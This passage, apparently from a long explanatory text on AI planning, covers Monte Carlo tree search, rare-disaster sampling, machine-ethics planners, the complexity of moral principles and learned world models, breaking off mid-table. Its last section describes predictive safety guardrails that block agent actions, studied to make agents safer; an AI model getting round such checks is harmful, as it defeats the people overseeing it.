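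2. Expansion: add a new action there.
3. Evaluation: continue from it to the horizon with a simple default policy, such as random actions.
4. Backup: add the run's result to the averages of all the actions on its path.

In UCT, the version of MCTS in Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), selection picks the action with the highest value of

$$\bar X_a+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}}$$

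where $\bar X_a$ is the average result of action $a$ so far, $n_a$ is how often the search has tried it from this state, and $n$ is how often the search has visited the state. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has tried less often. The constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus.

The table shows seven runs for the original delivery robot, with $c=\sqrt2$. The robot's total over two hours lies between −2 and 10 points, and the table rescales it to between 0 and 1.

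| Run | Score: deliver | Score: recharge | Actions simulated | Result | Average: deliver | Average: recharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | Deliver, short delivery | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| 2 | – | – | Recharge, short delivery | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 1.43 | Deliver, long round (fails) | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 1.73 | Recharge, long round (succeeds) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
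| 5 | 1.43 | 1.68 | Recharge, short delivery | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 1.52 | 1.45 | Deliver, short delivery | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 1.43 | 1.51 | Recharge, long round (succeeds) | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

In run 4 the averages are equal, and the search picks recharging because it has tried that action only once. By run 7 it has tried both second actions after recharging, so it applies the formula there too and picks the long round. Recharging now has the higher average. That average is still below its true value of 0.675 because it includes two short deliveries, but it will rise as more runs choose the long round.

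Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random two-player games. A game of 20 moves with two options each has about a million possible sequences. UCT needed on the order of a thousand runs, the square root of that number, much like alpha-beta search, the classic method for pruning game trees. With plain random rollouts, the rate of wrong moves stayed significant however long the search ran.

Kocsis and Szepesvári also gave a proof that UCT's chance of choosing a wrong action falls to zero as the number of runs grows. Shah and Xie (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that this proof is incomplete because of the logarithm in the bonus. They restore the guarantee with a bonus that grows as a power of $n$.

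Even so, the number of runs needed can be absurdly large. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) analyses a chain of 25 steps. At each step the agent can stop and collect a reward or carry on. Stopping at once gives a reward of 0.96, and each further step lowers the reward by 0.04 until it reaches zero, but carrying on to the very end gives a reward of 1. Until a run reaches the end, the agent gets more reward by stopping sooner, so UCT favours stopping early. A version of UCT with a power-of-$n$ bonus needs at least $2^{1024}$ runs to first reach the end, although an exhaustive search of the tree takes only $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, steps.

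Orseau and Munos found the same weakness in the selection rule of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, when its neural network gives both actions equal weight. A network that already favoured carrying on would make the search easier. The example is artificial, and a program that never revisited a finished sequence would avoid the problem. But the example requires accepting losses now for a gain later, which is what makes planning necessary.

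When the state is hidden, the agent can start each run from a state drawn at random from its belief. *Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments* (2020) describes how POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, extends MCTS in this way. POMCP stores the belief as a collection of sampled states. *DESPOT* instead fixes $K$ random scenarios in advance. Each scenario determines the outcome of every chance event, so a given sequence of actions leads to only one history in it. With 3 actions, 10 possible observations and 5 steps, the full tree has 24.3 million histories at its lowest level, while a tree built from 100 scenarios has at most 24,300.

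### Disasters that the sampling misses

Samples mostly contain likely events. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that this allows a deeper search in the same time, but it is dangerous when an unlikely event matters most. Suppose an action gains 1 point 999 times in 1,000 and loses 10,000 points the other time. Its expected value is about −9, so the agent should do nothing. If the agent runs 100 rollouts, there is a 90 per cent chance that none contains the loss, in which case it will value the action at +1.

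If one rollout contains the loss, the agent values the action at about −99. It makes the right choice, but it would make the same choice if the usual gain were 20 points, and then it would be wrong because the action would really be worth about +10.

A formula in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the number of rollouts needed for a reliable estimate. For an event of small probability $p$, the relative error after $m$ rollouts is about $1/\sqrt{mp}$. Estimating a one-in-1,000 chance to within 10 per cent therefore takes about 100,000 rollouts.

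Rare disasters also make the selection formula in MCTS harder to tune, because the constant $c$ has to suit the range of possible results. Kim and colleagues simulated a repeated choice between two options that normally lost about 30 and 70 points. With no disasters, $c=50$ worked well. When each option also had a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000 points, the same constant led to the better option only about 60 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. A constant of 400 worked well in this case but caused too much exploration when there were no disasters.

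One of their remedies is to copy any run that comes close to a disaster and continue each copy separately, so that the search covers more of what could happen from there. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2016) added importance sampling to *DESPOT*'s method. The planner samples the dangerous event more often than it really happens and gives it less weight to compensate. In the example above, it could sample the loss one time in ten and count each loss at a hundredth of its size, so 100 rollouts would contain about ten losses. Both remedies work only if the designer knows roughly which disasters to look for.

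Greater caution about the results doesn't solve this problem. Standard MCTS compares averages, so it treats a certain cost of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 as equal. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replace the average cost with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta Z}\bigr]$$

where $Z$ is the total cost and a higher $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. At $\beta=0.1$ the gamble counts as a cost of 6.2, and at $\beta=1$ as 9.3. They proved that their search converges on the best action by this measure, but their bound on the error grows exponentially with $\beta$, so a more cautious agent may need many more rollouts. And no measure of risk can take account of a loss that is missing from every rollout.

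The simulator may also leave out the loss. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) adapts sparse sampling to allow for errors in the simulator's probabilities, and the adapted version did better than the original where the dynamics were uncertain.

### Searching under several moral theories

All these planners add up rewards on one scale. Some researchers in machine ethics want a planner that can also consider duties, or several moral theories that disagree. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues build on hypothetical retrospection, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of imagining looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes.

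*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. The company should research the drug, because it can defend that decision even if the research fails, since the chance was worth taking, but it can't defend passing up the chance to save lives to make a beauty product.

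An earlier paper, *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) by Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, turns this into an algorithm. Each possible outcome of an action supplies an argument that the action was acceptable. An outcome of a different action defeats that argument if, according to some moral theory, that outcome was better and its action had better prospects beforehand. The agent picks the action whose undefeated outcomes have the highest total probability.

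Their test case is an automated library. A student is revising the night before an exam, and the system knows from other students' loans which book is useful. If it recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student uses it, which raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.7. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out how the system used their data. The expected utilities depend on how bad that would be:

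| Value of outcomes | Recommend | Stay silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass +1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Pass +1, others find out −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Pass +1, others find out −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Stay silent |

In all three cases, judging the actions in retrospect gives the same answer as expected utility, and it always will when value is measured on a single scale. No one can successfully argue against the action with the highest expected utility, because no alternative had better prospects.

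The two methods can differ once the agent considers a second theory. Kolker and colleagues went back to the first row and added a rule against misusing personal data. Every outcome of recommending the book breaks the rule, so none is defensible. Staying silent is indefensible only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. The system therefore stays silent. It would do the same even if the book guaranteed a pass, so in this case the rule works as a veto.

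The 2023 algorithm needs someone to supply the possible outcomes. The 2025 version finds them by searching a Markov decision process and compares whole policies. In its main example, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin, and his next supply is two hours away. Each hour he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying. If he steals insulin from his neighbour Carla, the probability is 0.6 that both survive, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. With each death valued at −10, stealing at once has an expected utility of −5, and waiting the full two hours has an expected utility of −8.4.

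If a ban on theft ranks equally with utility, stealing is indefensible in every outcome, while waiting is indefensible only if Hal dies, which has a probability of 0.84. The procedure selects waiting, even though Hal will probably die, because it minimises the probability of an indefensible outcome and gives a theft the same weight as a death.

Kolker and colleagues also ran a longer version with 10-minute steps that treated Hal's welfare and Carla's as separate theories. The planner chose theft when the two theories ranked equally, even after the researchers added the ban. When Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's, the planner kept Hal at home.

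The longer version has only 286 combinations of state and time, and the planner took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. Kolker and colleagues expect the planner's time and memory use to grow exponentially on larger problems, because a policy can have exponentially many possible histories and each one supplies an argument. Twenty steps with two outcomes each give more than a million histories. They suggest sampling the histories, but a planner that did so could miss a rare disaster, and would then lack the argument against a policy that risks it.

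## Why the best plan is hard to compute

An agent that searches through sequences of actions has to predict what each plan would lead to and find the best plan among all those it could carry out. To measure the work of searching separately, suppose the agent has a causal oracle, an imaginary device that gives the value of the outcome of any action or plan in one step. Prediction then takes almost no computation, and the remaining work can be measured by the number of queries the agent has to make.

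### Questions for the oracle

An agent choosing just one of $n$ candidate actions can evaluate each action and take the one with the highest value, which requires $n$ evaluations. If it scores pleasure, fairness and trust separately and adds up the scores, it needs $3n$ evaluations, which is still very few.

Most agents can take more than one action at once, however. Suppose a hospital's program chooses from a list of $n$ drugs. Two blood thinners might each help a patient but cause dangerous bleeding together, so the program can't work out the value of a combination from the values of the separate drugs. It has to evaluate every combination, and there are $2^n-1$ combinations of at least one drug, since each drug is either included or left out.

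The order can matter too, for instance if a drug against nausea works only when the patient takes it before the others. There are $n!/(n-k)!$ ways to choose $k$ drugs and put them in order, so the number of ordered plans is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{n!}{(n-k)!}$$

For four drugs this is $4+12+24+24=64$.

| Candidate actions | Questions for the best single action | Questions for the best set | Questions for the best ordered plan |
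|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | $6.6\times10^{18}$ |
| 30 | 30 | 1,073,741,823 | $7.2\times10^{32}$ |

If an oracle could evaluate a billion plans a second, the agent could find the best subset of 30 available actions in about a second, but finding the best ordered plan from only 20 actions would take about 210 years. Both figures assume that the agent takes each action at most once.

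Limiting the length of the plan greatly reduces the number of plans the agent has to evaluate. If it can take only one or two of 30 actions, there are 465 possible sets of actions, or 900 plans if order matters. With $n$ candidate actions and a fixed limit of $k$, the number of ordered plans grows roughly as $n^k$, which is polynomial in $n$. But an agent with 1,000 candidate actions and a limit of five still has almost a thousand trillion ordered plans.

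### When the agent can skip questions

All these counts assume that any combination can have any value. In that case, the agent has to ask about every plan, because any plan it skipped might be the best one, and the agent couldn't tell from the other answers.

If a plan's value is the sum of the values of its actions, the agent can evaluate each action separately and take every one with a positive value. Choosing among 30 actions then takes 30 evaluations instead of about a billion.

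Many real problems lie between these extremes. Suppose the value of a combination of drugs depends only on the separate drugs and on how each pair interacts. For 30 drugs, 465 questions are then enough to calculate the value of any combination, but finding the best one can still be hard. Fortnow's example of searching for a large group of mutual friends on Facebook is a problem of this kind. If each person adds 1 to a group's value and each pair who aren't friends subtracts 2, the best group is the largest one in which everyone is friends with everyone else.

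### Predicting without an oracle

Real agents have no oracle, so they must work out how likely each outcome is. One common tool is the Bayesian network, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1985. It is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Each variable also has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it.

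Take the delivery robot and its courtyard gate. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.25. The caretaker is late with probability 0.5 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. The gate is locked with probability 0.8 if the caretaker is late and 0.05 otherwise. The robot works along the chain one link at a time:

$$P(\text{late})=0.25\times0.5+0.75\times0.1=0.2$$

$$P(\text{locked})=0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.05=0.2$$

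When each variable has two possible values, a link takes about four multiplications. A chain of 100 variables therefore takes about 400, even though the variables have $2^{100}$ possible combinations of values.

Exact probabilities are much harder to calculate in other networks, and Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that the problem is NP-hard for Bayesian networks in general. One way to see this is to turn a 3-SAT problem into a network. A separate fair coin flip sets each of the $n$ variables to true or false. Each condition has a node that is true if the coin flips satisfy it, and a final node is true exactly when all the conditions hold. The probability that the final node is true is the number of solutions divided by $2^n$. This is above zero only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so an agent that could always calculate the probability quickly could also quickly tell whether a solution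 exists.

An agent that needs only a rough answer can simulate the coin tosses many times. With 10,000 rollouts, it can usually estimate the probability of the final node to within one percentage point, though it may miss a rare disaster.

Approximate answers are also hard to compute when the agent must account for something it has observed. Suppose it learns that the final node is true and wants to know the probability that the first coin came up heads. It has to discard every rollout in which the final node is false, which may be nearly all of them. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating such probabilities is NP-hard in general. In this network, an agent that could always estimate them with an error below 0.5 could find a solution by fixing the coins one at a time, each on the side its estimate favoured. Approximation is easier when none of the tables contains probabilities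 close to zero, but the tables in this network contain many zeros.

### Simulating one plan and comparing them all

Even an agent with an accurate outcome model has to decide how many plans to run through it. *Bounded Morality*, by Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, treats the total computing time as the time to simulate one plan multiplied by the number of plans compared. The time per plan is proportional to the horizon multiplied by the size of the model, which the paper measures by counting the people or groups in the model and the links between them.

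Their example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one user who connects them. Polarisation spreads along the links. Sanctions reduce it at first but also cause resentment, which fades slowly. The moderator of the network can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. The scores measure welfare, and higher is better:

| Horizon | Sanction extremists | Sanction extremists and connector |
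|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 steps | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner that looks only two steps ahead picks the wrong policy, so it can't safely save time by shortening the horizon. Looking ten steps ahead is easy with two options, since each simulation only updates five users ten times. But if the moderator could choose at every step which of the five users to sanction, it would have 32 options at each step and $32^{10}$ possible plans, which is more than a thousand trillion.

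Kanwal and colleagues conjecture that the number of plans grows only polynomially with the horizon if the interactions are local enough. In the worst case, the growth is still exponential.

### Short descriptions of large worlds

Planning programs usually work from a list of facts and actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A short list can describe an enormous number of states, because $n$ yes-or-no facts allow $2^n$ of them.

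Suppose an agent faces a row of switches, all off, and wants to turn them all on. It can turn on a switch only if every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns those switches off. The agent needs seven steps for three switches and 1,073,741,823 for 30, although the description of the problem fits on a page. The time needed just to write out the plan grows exponentially with the number of switches.

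Tom Bylander proved in the early 1990s that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for problems described in this way. A computer can do it with little memory by trying each state as the plan's halfway point. It checks whether the first half is possible, reuses the same memory to check the second, and splits each half again in the same way. With 30 facts, about 30 rounds of halving reduce the plan to single steps, but trying every possible halfway point takes an enormous amount of time.

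Planning is much easier if the description lists every state separately. Bellman's method for Markov decision processes goes through every combination of state, action and next state once for each step of the horizon. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that makes a billion operations, which take a computer about a second. The running time is polynomial in the number of states, so a fully observed decision process is tractable when its states are listed this way. For the 30 switches, the running time would still be polynomial in the length of the list, but the list would have more than a billion entries.

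Planning is also hard when an agent has to look after many simple things at once. In a nursery with more children than carers, for example, each child's mood changes whether or not a carer is watching. Mathematicians call scheduling the carers a restless bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A single child with three possible moods is easy to plan for, but 20 such children have about 3.5 billion combinations of moods. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether the best schedule in such a problem earns any reward at all, even if nothing happens by chance. Guaranteeing even 1 per cent of the best possible reward is just as hard, because a planner that could do so would also show whether any reward was possible.

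### Hidden states

When the agent can't see the state, planning is hard even if the problem description lists every state. In 1987 Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for a partially observable Markov decision process with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. With two possible observations at each step, 30 steps can produce more than a billion histories, and the best policy may need a separate instruction for each.

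Without a limit on the horizon, the problem is undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can tell, for every such process, whether some policy reaches the goal with more than a given probability. Their result doesn't always rule out a good approximation. If rewards lose value with each step of delay, as in the tasks that Kearns and colleagues studied, a planner can get arbitrarily close to the best value by using a long enough finite horizon, though the search may still take far too long.

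### Are some moral theories cheaper to follow?

Two analyses appear to disagree about whether an agent that followed moral rules would have less to compute than a consequentialist one. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, found that consequentialism and deontology belong to equivalent complexity classes, and that hedonism is less complex than either. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that in Reynolds's analysis both theories took exponential time in the worst case. But Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, found that deontology takes far less computation than utilitarianism. Stenseke and Balkenius call the results conflicting.

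The two analyses cover different tasks. Reynolds defined a condition that an agent must meet under each theory when it evaluates its actions, and analysed how long it takes to meet that condition. Lindner and colleagues started from an existing plan and asked how long it takes to check whether a moral principle permits it. In their model, a designer has already given a moral value to every action and fact.

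The trolley problem illustrates the checks. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The five together are worth 5 if they live and −5 if they die, and the one is worth 1 or −1. Pulling the lever therefore gives a total of 4, and doing nothing gives −4. In a second version, the bystander can stop the tram only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. The totals for the lives are the same, but the designer has also given the act of pushing a value of −1.

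| Principle | What a permissible plan must satisfy | Pull the lever | Push the man | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | No action in it is bad in itself | Permitted | Forbidden | Linear |
| Do no harm | Leaving out actions would prevent none of the final harms | Forbidden | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means | No harm helps to bring about the goal | Permitted | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
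| Double effect | No bad actions, goals or means, some good goal, and a positive total | Permitted | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | No available plan would prevent any of the final harms | Forbidden | Forbidden | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarian | No available plan would lead to a higher total | Permitted | Permitted | PSPACE-complete |

The deontological check is fast because the program only has to look up the value of each action. A plan with twice as many actions takes twice as long to check.

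To check for harm, the program has to work out what would have happened if the agent had left out any combination of the plan's actions. Suppose a robot turns on two taps and either one would flood the room. The room would still flood if the robot left out only one of these actions, so testing them separately would wrongly suggest that the robot did no harm. A plan of 20 actions has more than a million combinations to consider. The check is co-NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly confirm a counterexample, in this case a shortened plan that avoids the harm, but finding one may take exponential time.

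The utilitarian check is harder because the program has to compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done. Lindner and colleagues prove this by turning any planning problem into a moral one. Suppose the agent can press a button at any time for 1 point. A second button is also worth 1 point, but it works only after the agent has solved the planning problem. Nothing else has any value. A plan to press only the first button scores 1 point, so it is permissible only if the agent could never score 2, meaning that the planning problem has no solution. To check this one-action plan, the program has to determine whether the planning problem has a solution, which may be as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

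The Asimovian principle takes just as much computation to apply, even though it doesn't involve adding up values. It requires the agent to prevent harm wherever it can, so the program must again search all the available plans. The amount of computation depends on whether a principle requires comparing a plan with every alternative, and some moral rules require this too.

Deontology also loses its computational advantage when the agent has to find a plan instead of checking one. To find a permissible plan under the deontological principle, the agent can delete all the bad actions and search for a way to reach its goal with the rest. This is ordinary planning, which is PSPACE-complete. Finding a permissible plan is in the same complexity class under both theories, so Lindner and colleagues' results are compatible with an analysis that finds no difference between the theories.

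The linear result also depends on the designer's labels. A program can look up whether lying is bad, but to tell whether another errand will make the robot break a promise, it has to predict when the robot will get back. In many cases, someone has to work out what the actions lead to before a rule is available. Stenseke and Balkenius demonstrated this with simulated agents in ten situations, where each action had a value between −40 and 40 that the agent could discover only by trying it. One agent compared all the recorded values before each decision. Another saved the best action in each situation as a rule. Both ended up choosing the best actions, but the agent with rules used a twentieth of the computing steps. Its rules worked because the same ten situations recurred with the same values.

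### Worst cases and typical cases

A complexity class describes how the computation needed to solve a family of problems grows with their size, so a single dilemma doesn't have a complexity class. A computer can apply all six principles to the trolley problem almost instantly, because the bystander has only two options. Like NP-hardness, the PSPACE result for the utilitarian principle describes the worst case and doesn't show how common hard cases are.

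Some NP-hard problems are easy at the sizes that matter. Suppose a charity has £1 million to spend on a choice of 100 projects whose benefits add up. Choosing the best set under a budget is NP-hard, and there are $2^{100}$ sets. But if every project costs a whole number of thousands of pounds, a program can go through the projects one by one and record the most good the charity could do with each budget from £0 to £1 million, in steps of £1,000. This takes about 100,000 steps. The method becomes impractical only if the amounts have so many digits that the program can't keep a record for each possible budget, and charity budgets don't have that many digits.

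The difficulty of a problem can depend on how many conditions it has per variable. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque generated random 3-SAT problems in 1992 and found that the hardest had about 4.3 conditions per variable. A program soon finds a solution when there are far fewer conditions, because many solutions exist, and it soon runs into a contradiction when there are far more. A designer who tests a planner only on loosely constrained problems may therefore be surprised by how much it slows down when the constraints get tighter.

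The best plan can also be much harder to find than a good one. In the blocks world, a standard test problem for planners, a robot arm must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. But the arm can put every misplaced block on the table and then build the stacks from the bottom up, which never takes more than twice as many moves as the shortest plan. A simple method like this doesn't work for every problem. In the nursery, even a poor guarantee is PSPACE-hard to achieve.

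Typical cases are a poor guide to difficulty when someone else chooses the problem. Encryption relies on this, since the sender can give an attacker a hard problem by picking a key at random from a range in which almost every key is hard to find. An agent's opponents may likewise make its problems hard on purpose, and the agent also has to work out what those opponents will do.

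## Learned simulators and how their errors mislead

In most of the examples so far, a designer wrote the agent's outcome model by hand, as a physics simulator or a list of preconditions and effects. Nobody can do this for the whole web, or for every kitchen a household robot might enter. The agent can instead use a world model, an outcome model learned from data.

### Training and using a world model

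The data are records of what happened: a state, the action the agent took, the reward, and the next state. If there are few states, counting is enough. The estimated probability of reaching $s'$ by taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

where $N(s,a)$ is how often the agent took $a$ in $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ is how often this led to $s'$. If the delivery robot has tried the courtyard gate 100 times and found it locked 20 times, it puts the chance of a locked gate at 0.2, with a standard error of 0.04. That is accurate enough, since the robot would change its route only if the chance were above one in three.

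Counting doesn't work for camera images, because the robot hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice. Designers then train a neural network to predict the next state $\hat s_{t+1}$ and the reward $\hat r_t$. The training program compares each prediction with the record and adjusts the network to reduce an error such as

$$\|\hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\|^2+(\hat r_t-r_t)^2$$

A network can generalise to states similar to those in the records, but it also produces predictions for states that are nothing like them. If the robot made all its visits on weekdays, it has no data about Sundays, but the network will still give a probability for a Sunday.

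An agent can search with the finished model whenever it makes a decision, as it would with a hand-written simulator. It can also train a policy inside the model beforehand, by trying actions in simulated runs and making those that earn more reward more likely. A trained policy responds faster than a search, but may respond badly to situations the simulated runs didn't include.

### From MuZero to Genie 4

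*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches with a learned model. The model converts the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. From a hidden state and an action, it predicts the next hidden state and the reward. It also predicts which moves are promising and how good the position is, and Monte Carlo tree search uses these predictions to choose a move. The hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the screen, so the model can leave out details that don't affect the score. MuZero played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level and set a new state of the art on Atari video games.

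Dreamer, a series of programs begun in 2019, trains a policy inside a learned model of its environment. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. Every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps of play. A physical robot would wear out or injure someone long before taking that many trial steps.

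Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore trained Dreamer 4 without letting it play the game at all. It had only 2,541 hours of recorded human play, and its training had three phases:

1. The world model learned to predict the next video frame from the earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The program learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task.
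3. It improved its policy by trial and error inside the world model, with a penalty for straying too far from what the human players did.

Hafner and colleagues then tested the policy in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of them and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. The best competing agent, a vision-language model trained to imitate the same recordings, made the pickaxe in 11 per cent. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so Dreamer 4 was still far below human level. But it had learned a task that takes more than 20,000 actions without any practice in the real game.

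A person also attempted 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in Oasis, an earlier model of the same game. In Oasis, placing a few blocks made large structures appear that nobody had built. An agent that planned inside Oasis could conclude that the quickest way to build a house is to place a few blocks and wait. Dreamer 4's model could use only the last 9.6 seconds of video, so it could lose track of anything out of view for longer.

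By late 2026, world models could generate many kinds of scenes. Google DeepMind released Genie 4 in October. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) describe it in *Genie 4* as an interactive simulation that runs in real time, with sound. The user starts from a text description or an image and moves around in the scene. According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, the model supports about a minute of continuous interaction, objects can change as the simulation goes on, and interactions between several independent agents remain a research problem.

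The page also shows an early use in robotics, in which a language model plans a task and Genie 4 generates a video of a robot carrying it out. Genie 4 receives the steps of the plan as captions during generation. Such a video is weak evidence that the plan would work, because the captions specify what should happen next.

### Language models as simulators

A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what happens when people click buttons, run commands or drop things, so it can serve as a world model without further training. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built an early agent of this kind, WebDreamer, which carries out tasks on websites. At each step it does the following:

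1. A language model looks at the page, proposes several candidate actions and discards the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, a language model describes how the page would change.
3. A language model rates each description 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track and 0 if the action would be a mistake. WebDreamer averages several ratings.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page that results and starts again.

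In one example, the agent wants to find a disk in an online shop. It can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. Clicking "Electronics" gets the highest average, 0.8, so the agent does that.

Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on 100 tasks on real websites, with GPT-4o as the language model. It completed 37 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for an agent that acted without simulating. They also compared it with an agent that explored by clicking and then going back. This kind of exploration is possible only on a test site that researchers can reset, because going back on a real site doesn't cancel an order. Across the test sites, the exploring agent completed slightly more tasks than WebDreamer. On the test shopping site, it took 786 seconds per task, compared with 179 for WebDreamer and 88 for the agent without simulation.

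To check that the simulation itself made the difference, Gu and colleagues had the language model rate the candidate actions directly, without describing their results. This helped a little, but much less than the full procedure.

Other designers have since adopted the same procedure. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) describes it as a common protocol for agents that operate graphical interfaces. In this protocol, a world model predicts the next screen for each candidate action, and a separate scorer picks the best action.

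### How accurate the predictions are

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models exactly predict the next state of text-based environments, including ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (science experiments), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (online shopping). They compared models shown three examples with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that they had trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs.

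They also tested longer runs, in which an agent attempted a task inside the trained world model and they then replayed its actions in the real environment. The last column gives the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real environment, averaged over seven agents.

| Environment | Exact predictions, best model with three examples | Exact predictions, trained model | Success kept in replay |
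|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77% | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld | 73% | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld | 49% | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop | 66% | 79.1% | 67% |

The trained model did well where a fixed set of rules governs what happens. It did worse on WebShop, where predicting the search results requires knowing what the shop sells. The exact-match figure for TextWorld is low partly because different sentences can describe the same state, and these differences in wording do no harm when the plan is carried out. The replays are also a hard test, because the agent can't react when the real environment responds differently from the simulated one.

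In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team tested how well models predict what happens in seven domains, including web pages, desktop computers, phones and command-line terminals. Their benchmark has 2,170 cases recorded from real environments. A language model compares each prediction with what happened and scores it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The best model, trained by the team on more than 10 million recorded runs, averaged 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Factual accuracy was the lowest of the five scores. The models usually got the form of a response right but were less reliable about its content, such as what a file contained.

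Most tests of this kind score one step at a time, from a correct starting state. *GUI-CC* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict screens, instead feeds each predicted screen back in as the starting point for the next prediction. An agent that plans several steps ahead uses its model the same way, so this test is a better guide to how the model will perform in planning.

### Whether foresight helps

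The Qwen Team argue that being able to predict the results of its actions should in principle never make an agent do worse. This is true of an ideal agent, which could always ignore the predictions. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested whether it is true of real agents. They gave nine models access to an exact simulator, a copy of the environment in which the agent could try an action without consequences. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a way through a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

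With the simulator available, six of the nine models completed fewer tasks on average, one did equally well, and two improved slightly. GPT-4o's average fell from 40 to 36 per cent, while GPT-5's rose from 47 to 48. The agents did even worse when the researchers required them to simulate before acting. Some repeatedly simulated the same moves without making progress. Others misread the results or used the simulator only to confirm an action they already favoured.

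These failures can't be due to prediction errors, because the predictions were exact. WebDreamer may have done better because its program always simulates several actions and picks the one with the highest score, whereas Qian and colleagues let the language model decide what to simulate and how to interpret the result. The tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Foresight might still be useful if it prevented harm. *SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail that predicts the risks of an action before a computer-using agent takes it. With strong language models making the predictions, agents scored better on a benchmark of harmful computer use. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared agents that didn't use predictions with agents that had a guardrail checking every relevant action. If the world model predicted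 a violation, the guardrail blocked the action and the agent had to propose another. For instance, the guardrail might stop an agent from publishing a report that still contained private identifiers.

The table shows their results for digital office tasks, scored from 0 to 100, and for simulated household tasks, scored as the percentage that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Agent | Office safety: no check → check | Office completion: no check → check | Safe household success: no check → check |
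|---|---|---|---|
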